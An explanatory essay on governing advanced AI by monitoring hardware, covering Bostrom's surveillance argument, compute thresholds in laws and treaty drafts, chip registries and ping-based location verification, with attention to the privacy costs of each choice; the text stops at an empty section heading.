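# Monitoring hardware instead of people in the governance of advanced AI, and what it costs in privacy

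## What it means to monitor objects instead of people

Object monitoring means collecting information about physical things (where they are, how many there are, what they are doing) to enforce a rule. Person monitoring means collecting information about identified or identifiable individuals for the same purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear sites, monitors objects when it tracks the uranium and plutonium in a country's nuclear plants. A court that orders an offender to wear an ankle tag monitors a person, because the tag records a named person's movements.

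Some researchers want to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by monitoring hardware. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, carried a proposal for an "IAEA for AI" that would track the global flow of specialised chips and check that AI developers use their computing power for the purposes they declare. This approach is attractive because governments might be able to enforce limits on the most powerful systems without reading anyone's messages or following anyone around. How well it protects privacy depends on which machines governments monitor and how closely, because monitoring a machine can reveal what its owner and users are doing.

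### Chips, data centres and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

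If 20,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at full speed for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. A real training run on the same chips would total less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Companies keep AI chips in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of machines with power, cooling and network connections. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* describes sites as big as a football field that draw as much electricity as a small town. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of these chips, too many to buy or run inconspicuously. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the computing power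 used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every five and a half months. Chips are also physical, whereas anyone can copy algorithms and data, as Lennart Heim argued in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The worry behind hardware monitoring is older than the current interest in chips, and its best-known statement ends with surveillance of people rather than machines. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

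Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, governments could not rely on secrecy, because other scientists would rediscover the method, or on confiscating the ingredients, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Even the threat of terrible punishment would not deter the few people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people.

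The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, a set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He doubts that humanity will stop inventing things or that anyone can reform every member of the residual. The remaining options are stronger global governance and "preventive policing", the ability to intercept practically every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeds.

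Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears one around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year.

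He does not say that anyone should build it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true (though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false), and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against more surveillance. He lists several of the harms. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, people with unpopular beliefs would lose the refuge of anonymity, and everybody else might become more guarded and conventional. Even a system on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk whatever its builders intend. But he also points out that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build a reliable surveillance system. He concludes that the hypothesis supplies one reason in favour of such capacities, but that other considerations may outweigh it.

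Bostrom calls restricting access to materials and equipment a great way to reduce some threats, but says that it fails when the ingredients, like the glass in his example, are already all over the economy. This is the step in the argument that matters most for object monitoring. Restricting access can work for real nuclear weapons, and the case for watching AI chips rests on the claim that it can also work for advanced AI, at least for now. Bostrom also recommends partial measures in biotechnology, including better tracking of key materials and equipment, but he pairs them with background checks and the monitoring of scientists in laboratories. He warns that these measures would cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

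The freedom tag is also meant to address destructive power in the hands of individuals. Where the danger comes from a few states with strong incentives to use a weapon first, Bostrom doubts that watching citizens would help much. He suggests dismantling the weapons and setting up an inspection regime. He lists AI among the technologies that might create this second kind of danger, so even by his own account the tag is not the obvious tool for it.

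The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that mass surveillance could enlarge the group it targets, the apocalyptic residual. Stronger surveillance and policing might gradually lead to totalitarianism, which radicalises some of the people who live under it. Some of them join the residual, and the case for more surveillance grows. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity because of the violence of China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and work against totalitarian movements.

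The mechanism is believable, but Ćirković supports it with a novel and scholarship on totalitarian regimes, and doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. Because nobody knows how many destructive people a given technology would need, Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. If doubling it adds about as much, the backlash would have to multiply the residual many times over to cancel out a very effective surveillance system, though a much smaller increase would cancel out a mediocre one. Ćirković concedes that in an unlucky world something like the freedom tag might be necessary.

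### The bag and the dog

Both writers treat the harms of surveillance as inherent to it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether those harms are unavoidable, or whether one could suppress catastrophic risks and still guarantee liberties at least as good as today's. He calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that there are other ways out. He notes that past surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that built them, with little outside oversight, so designers have hardly explored the alternatives.

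Ben Garfinkel had sketched part of an answer in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He begins with the usual view that privacy and security trade off against each other, and illustrates it with a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer can either open the bag and see everything else in it, some of which may be very personal, or leave it shut and learn nothing about the bomb. With only those two options, each gain in security means some loss of privacy.

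In the second version, the officer has a bomb-sniffing dog and opens a bag only if the dog barks. A dog that never errs would reveal only whether the bag contains a bomb. This would provide as much security as searching every bag, and people without bombs would keep their privacy. The trade-off between security and privacy in the first version therefore came from the officer's crude tools. The dog also makes the officer more accountable, because the owner can see the dog check the bag and hear whether it barks, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

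Real dogs make mistakes, and Garfinkel points out that the less accurate the dog, the more it violates privacy. Suppose that 10,000 people pass a checkpoint and one carries a bomb. Opening every bag exposes 9,999 innocent people, while a perfect dog exposes none. A dog that barks at 1 per cent of harmless bags exposes about 100, and roughly 99 in 100 of its barks are false alarms. If it also misses one bomb in ten, the public loses some security as well. Training the dog to bark more readily would catch more bombs but also lead to more searches of harmless bags. Handlers must therefore still trade privacy against security, though the trade is better than it was without the dog.

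Garfinkel thinks the trade-off is real and does not claim that technology can abolish it. He complains that people spend their effort on choosing a point along it when they could be improving its terms, for instance with cryptographic methods that analyse data without collecting it in readable form. He extends the idea to agreements between states. Governments refuse arms inspections partly because an inspector may see details of a weapon's design or a company's trade secrets, so a narrower check might make an agreement possible. For an AI chip, the equivalent of the ideal dog would be a test that shows whether the chip is taking part in a forbidden training run, but reveals nothing about the data, the code or the people involved.

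### Where objects lead back to people

The dog example concerns how narrow a search is, which is separate from the choice between monitoring objects and monitoring people. An officer who empties a bag is also inspecting an object, but learns a great deal about its owner. In *People watching*, Wang and Tucker (2022) define monitoring as the systematic collection of data about the behaviour of both people and objects. They add that others can combine these data with seemingly unrelated data sets, sometimes with dramatic effects on privacy.

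The distinction between monitoring objects and monitoring people is one of degree, because objects have owners, users and locations. Monitoring a sealed store of plutonium reveals little about anybody's private life. The location of a chip in a data centre mostly identifies a company and a building, while that of a graphics card in someone's bedroom reveals their home address. A mobile phone goes nearly everywhere its owner goes, and Bostrom repeats the description of it as a tracking device that also makes calls. Nielsen remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen. Apple gets much of that knowledge through devices, but it would be odd to call this object monitoring for that reason.

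How much monitoring reveals about people depends as much on what is measured as on which object is monitored. A record that a data-centre chip has been busy for a month reveals very little about individuals, but a log of the requests it answered during inference could contain someone's medical questions. Supporters of hardware monitoring accept that this is a problem. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that naïve or poorly scoped approaches carry significant privacy risks and could centralise power. One safeguard the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists is to exclude small-scale computing entirely, so that home graphics cards would not be monitored.

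### What a designer has to settle

Wang and Tucker suggest asking what any monitoring process observes, which behaviours it turns into data, which properties of those data it records, and how people use the records. A scheme that enforces a rule also needs legal powers and consequences, so a designer of hardware monitoring has six questions to answer.

1. Which objects? They have to be necessary for the dangerous activity and rare elsewhere, or the scheme ends up where Bostrom's government did, confiscating glass. Someone also has to set a threshold, the amount of compute or number of chips above which the rule applies.

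2. Where are they? A regulator cannot inspect a machine that it cannot find, and an owner's declaration of where the machine stands may be false.

3. What do they do? The same chips can train a new model, run an old one or forecast the weather. If the rule concerns only some of these uses, knowing the location is not enough.

4. Who learns what? The owner, the manufacturer, a national regulator and a foreign inspector might each see different things, and the designer has to decide how close each of them gets to the ideal dog and how close to the open bag.

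5. Under what authority? Somebody needs a legal right to demand records and enter buildings, and the owners need some way to challenge a demand.

6. What happens on a breach? Wang and Tucker separate passive monitoring, which only observes and records, from active monitoring, in which the records set off an intervention. If a chip disappears from its declared place, the response could be a letter, an inspection, a fine or a prosecution. Investigators will also want to know who had the chip last, and from then on they are asking about a person.

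## Choosing which hardware to monitor and where to set the threshold

Bostrom's imaginary government could not control glass, metal and batteries because everyone already had them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI chips differ from such materials in four ways. They are detectable by their power use, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling or networking. They are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast each type runs. Their supply chain is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making most of the world's advanced AI chips and printing their finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

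A designer could ask the same four questions about any object, such as a DNA synthesiser. The table below applies them to the main ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute, training data, algorithms and trained models. The rows for chipmaking tools and data centres apply its scale to two objects it does not rate separately.

| Object | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
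|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (compute) | High | High | High | High |
| Chipmaking tools | High | High | High | High |
| Whole data centres | High if large, low if small | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model weights | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Training data, algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are less suitable targets than hardware because they are easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The best weights start out concentrated among the few developers who can produce them, but that advantage ends with the first leak, since running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Human talent is hard to count, and civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how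 far governments can control it.

Chipmaking tools do as well as chips on every property. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that there are so few chip factories and equipment makers that governments could halt production if they could not track it. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) But controlling tools affects only future supply, not the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies have already made. An advanced factory can also make phone processors as well as AI chips.

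Large data centres are easy to spot, but most also run ordinary software, so finding one does not show whether anyone is training AI there. Small ones look like other commercial buildings. Data centres matter mainly as places where inspectors would count chips.

In 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, but a regulator who relied on its sales records would miss the processors that Google designs itself. These provide about three quarters of Google's AI compute, and Google holds around 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Manufacturing is a tighter bottleneck than chip design, because TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, whoever designs them.

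### Chips, operations or companies

After choosing to monitor chips, the designer must decide what the threshold should measure. A government can limit how many chips an owner keeps together, limit the number of operations in one training run, or regulate every company above a certain size.

A limit on chips restricts computing capacity, measured in FLOP per second. An inspector can check it by counting the chips, without knowing what they have been used for. The drawback is that the limit applies equally to chips used for weather forecasting.

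A limit on training operations tracks the danger more closely. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. A high limit also automatically exempts smaller developers. But checking the total requires knowing how many chips the training run used, how heavily and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

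The two limits would also apply to different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A limit on training runs would therefore apply to them directly, while a limit on chips would apply to the cloud providers.

A law can avoid measuring hardware by regulating companies instead. It applies to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI in a year, and it covers that developer's conduct as a whole.

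### Thresholds in law and in treaty drafts

Existing laws mostly count training operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three states have since passed statutes on frontier AI safety, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute regime attaches any obligation to inference.

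Drafts of international agreements disagree far more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that give numbers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and license those above 10²⁵. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs at 10²⁵, the level at which the EU only adds duties. Two of the drafts also limit the speed of hardware. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for hardware faster than about 100 H100s and ban hardware faster than about 10,000. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher.

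The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, get approval and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. Models that existed before the agreement could not be trained further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 such models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because the weights of many are public, Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications to these models but not to prevent their use.

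The draft's hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group of chips would have to sit in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner networks them to work on the same job. A parallel limit on memory (1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s) is meant to stop people from spreading an illegal run across many small groups. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit, and a third in the same building would break it. Owners would keep their chips, although someone with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

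Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s by working back from the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore easily do a training run large enough to require monitoring, but a prohibited run would be impractical. The limit also had to be high enough that a collection of old games consoles wouldn't exceed it. They expect the limit to be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They describe all their numbers as guesses. The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

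### What the thresholds mean in chips and owners

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40 per cent of that on average. Over 90 days (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹), or about 32,000 chips. Sixteen of the same chips perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, one five-hundredth of that total, and would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. A rule therefore has to specify how to count operations, or its meaning will depend on the number format an engineer chooses.

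The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, with the price of the chips at the 2025 rate of $500,000 for 16.

| Training threshold | Where it appears | Chips for a 90-day run | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban in *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* | 320,000 | $10 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3,200 | $100 million |
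| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in Scher and colleagues | 320 | $10 million |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval in Scher and colleagues | 3 or 4 | $100,000 |

A patient developer needs fewer chips. Spread over a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is likely to affect only large companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can manage frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Hardware no longer limits them to that pace. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide error bars and much of the capacity serves customers, but even SpaceXAI had enough for 19 simultaneous runs of 32,000 chips.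 The threshold still applies to only a few firms, but it may soon cover many of the models each firm makes.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. On that total, everyone else's chips would fill at most about 135 clusters of 32,000. The number of other owners with that many chips is probably much smaller, because some hold several times as many.

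Much less is known about small owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of compute to "other" customers and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures. There seems to be no public count of the universities or individuals with more than 16 H100s, though Scher and colleagues say individuals rarely own so many. Koopmanschap and Barten mention one small university cluster with a capacity of half a megawatt, which would be enough for about 500 AI chips at about a kilowatt each. In 90 days, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the EU threshold but above the threshold for MIRI's ban. The university would also have about 30 times the number of chips permitted without monitoring.

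Lowering the threshold would sharply increase the number of data centres to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these sites may contain no AI chips, but an inspector would have to confirm that.

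### Why compute thresholds age badly

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can cover too many models and still miss some that matter. More models will exceed it as developers get more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Yet DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half the EU's threshold.

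*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces the appeal of compute thresholds to a period when models improved mainly through larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Regulators could track scarce chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and roughly predict the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this period may be over. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. At about that time, OpenAI released o1, which does better the longer it works on an answer, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many leading models at coding. This extra work happens during inference, so a threshold based on training compute does not count it.

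Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that any definition of training compute will last. Developers now use models to generate training data, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computation counts. Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers also have to decide whether to count the repeated operations. If models one day keep learning after release, the boundary between training and inference disappears. Each question has several defensible answers, and companies would have a reason to choose those that keep them just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit the details of training, at considerable cost to themselves and the companies.

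They propose regulating companies instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. These firms change more slowly than their models, and a law aimed at them can address risks not tied to any single model, such as careless handling of a secret algorithm. They compare this to banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change too fast.

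This is persuasive for domestic law, and SB 53's revenue test already partly applies it. It works less well between rival states, because a spending test relies on accounts. A government running a secret project would not publish any, but the project would still need chips and electricity. A spending test would also miss a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, though a compute threshold might well miss it too.

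Legislators can also let someone else change the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its thresholds, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. A domestic regulator concerned with the few most advanced developers is likely to want to raise the threshold as models grow, while a treaty body that wants to prevent models from reaching a fixed level of danger will have to lower it as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* gives its proposed agency the power to lower it.

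### The threshold as a privacy decision

Lowering the threshold brings in owners who are more like private individuals. An inventory of a company's 32,000 chips reveals almost nothing about anyone's personal life. A threshold of 16 chips would also cover start-ups, university laboratories and perhaps a few wealthy enthusiasts. If a home graphics card is a tenth as fast as an AI chip, it can perform about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at the same utilisation, so a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would cover computing that people can do at home.

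That is far below any current proposal, but the gap could close. Scher and colleagues note that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. A limit that started at 10²⁴ and fell at the same rate would reach 10²¹ in a little over six years. They think it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and "certainly not morally desirable" to try. This is one of their reasons for proposing to restrict AI research as well. Excluding small-scale computing, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends, protects home users only while dangerous training needs more hardware than a home can hold.

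Enforcement also tends to cover smaller amounts of hardware than the rule itself restricts. MIRI's draft would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to stop people from assembling a forbidden cluster out of individual chips. A person who lawfully bought a handful of chips could then appear in a record of buyers.

The training threshold affects a different group, the people whose information is in the training data. Under the same draft, a developer wanting to train above 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all the code and training data. The draft says this data may include health records and bank details, and calls for access logs and protection against copying. Sixteen chips can do a run of that size in about a week, so a hospital research group could do one. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt the group's run from declaration.

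A rule on inference would probably require an even lower threshold. If a few dozen chips can run a copy of a dangerous model, a threshold meant to catch every copy has to be set near that number, and the chips it covers would be the ones used to answer people's questions.

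## Registering AI chips and checking where they are

A regulator who has chosen a threshold still has to find the chips it covers. In most proposals, the manufacturer gives each chip an identity, someone records its owner and declared location, repeated checks test whether it is still there, and an investigator follows up when a check and the record disagree.

Most of the work on registering and locating AI chips comes from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. It wants to detect diversion, which means moving a legally sold chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. By some estimates, hundreds of thousands of chips have already been diverted. An agreement to limit AI training would require tracking many more owners, including American ones, but could use the same methods.

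### Giving each chip an identity and a record

An inspector who only counts chips is easy to fool. A company with two data centres could truck the same servers from one to the other before each visit. Serial numbers make this harder, but false labels are easy to print.

A cryptographic identity is harder to fake. Nvidia puts a digital certificate into every data-centre GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Register. In such schemes, the chip holds a secret key and the manufacturer vouches for a matching public key. Anyone can send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with the secret key, and check the signature with the public key. Engineers call a signed statement that hardware makes about itself "attestation". TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)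 reports that Nvidia's tracking software supports attestation only on the company's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the older H100.

A chip registry links this identity to an owner and a declared location, and somebody has to update it at every sale. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a server maker, a distributor and a reseller may each handle a chip before its final user receives it, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. A useful entry would also record the date of the last successful check and whether the chip is running, in storage or scrapped.

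*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining location checks with a central registry. Without a registry, a regulator who gets a reply from a chip in Jakarta cannot tell whether the chip is supposed to be there, and would never notice the chips that do not reply.

### Audits, owners' certificates and hidden trackers

An inspector who visits a site can tell which room a chip is in, even if the chip has no power, and doesn't have to check every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips on the site's inventory are missing and the inspector checks 300 entries at random, the chance that all 300 chips are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing the loss, whether the site's inventory lists 5,000 chips or 50,000.

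Chips can still disappear the day after an inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections also have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because owners could otherwise move incriminating objects off the site before inspectors arrive. Short notice matters most when an owner is hiding something on site. It matters less when the chips have gone to China, because the owner would need to bring them back or borrow others, and borrowed chips would have the wrong identities.

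Certification by the owner is much cheaper. The company states that its chips are all where they should be and supplies its own records as evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Release notes*, the company's software can produce a digitally signed inventory report. The signature shows that nobody has altered the report since the software issued it, but the report would omit any chip that the owner never enrolled. Certification therefore works best for companies with a lot to lose from a false statement.

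US authorities have also secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments with a high risk of diversion to China, according to a 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers are commonly in the packaging, and some are about the size of a smartphone, though in one 2024 case they were inside the servers, according to I-Connect007. People involved in diversion said they inspect shipments for trackers. A tracker in the packaging may lead investigators to a warehouse or a middleman, but once someone unpacks the box and throws the tracker away, it provides no further information about the chips.

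### How a ping limits the distance

A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. The operator first sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places. Each check then has four steps.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the registered public key.
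4. The operator converts the elapsed time into the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. They have to go out and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t*.

Each millisecond of round trip adds 100 km to the bound on the chip's distance. Unless the operator can measure and subtract the time the chip spends signing, that time counts as travel time and makes the bound looser, though still correct.

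Suppose a company registers a chip in Singapore and the regulator fears it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal in fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply from the chip in less time, the chip is not in Shenzhen. It could still be elsewhere in China, because the southern coast of Hainan island is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply in under 20 milliseconds rules out Hainan too. Even with a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 200 km of the server, which includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

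A slow reply does not show where a chip is. A chip in Shenzhen might take 40 milliseconds to reply, but so might a chip in Singapore if its data took an indirect route or was delayed by network congestion. Congestion only adds time, so the operator can ping the chip repeatedly and keep the fastest reply.

Deliberately delaying the reply doesn't help a smuggler, because it only widens the area in which the chip might be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats such a delay as a warning sign in itself. To pass the check, the smuggler would need to make the reply faster. A relay in Singapore could receive the random number and forward it to the chip in Shenzhen, but would then have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for the chip's signature.

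The figure of 100 km per millisecond assumes ordinary fibre. Light in a vacuum travels at about 300,000 km per second, and radio waves in air travel almost as fast. A regulator who wants a bound that no technology can beat must therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. A reply then rules out Shenzhen only if it arrives within about 17 milliseconds (2,600 ÷ 150 = 17.3).

| Round trip to a Singapore server | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
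|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 17 ms | 1,700 km | 2,550 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal used fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

A smuggler would need something like a chain of microwave towers or satellite laser links between the two cities to exploit the difference. Using the stricter limit has little downside here, because a chip that is actually in Singapore should be able to respond to a server in the same city within a few milliseconds.

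Verifying a chip's location costs more near the border of a forbidden area. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which the chip's reply has to arrive within 6 milliseconds, the time light in a vacuum would take to reach a forbidden area 900 km away and return. Signals in real networks travel much more slowly. If a signal takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as in a direct fibre, an honest chip will meet the deadline only if a trusted server is within 100 km. For a data centre 150 km from the border, the deadline shrinks to 1 millisecond and the server would have to be within about 17 km. Building enough trusted servers might be prohibitively expensive, especially in places where smuggling is common.

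CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre covers that distance and returns in a third of a millisecond, so small timing errors matter. At that accuracy, a ping can't reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but it works poorly indoors, and IAPS considers it easier to fake. For export control, an error of 20 or even 50 miles is usually acceptable, because the rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in. The error would matter more under MIRI's draft treaty, where inspectors need to know whether 17 chips are in one building or two.

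### Copied keys and chips that do not answer

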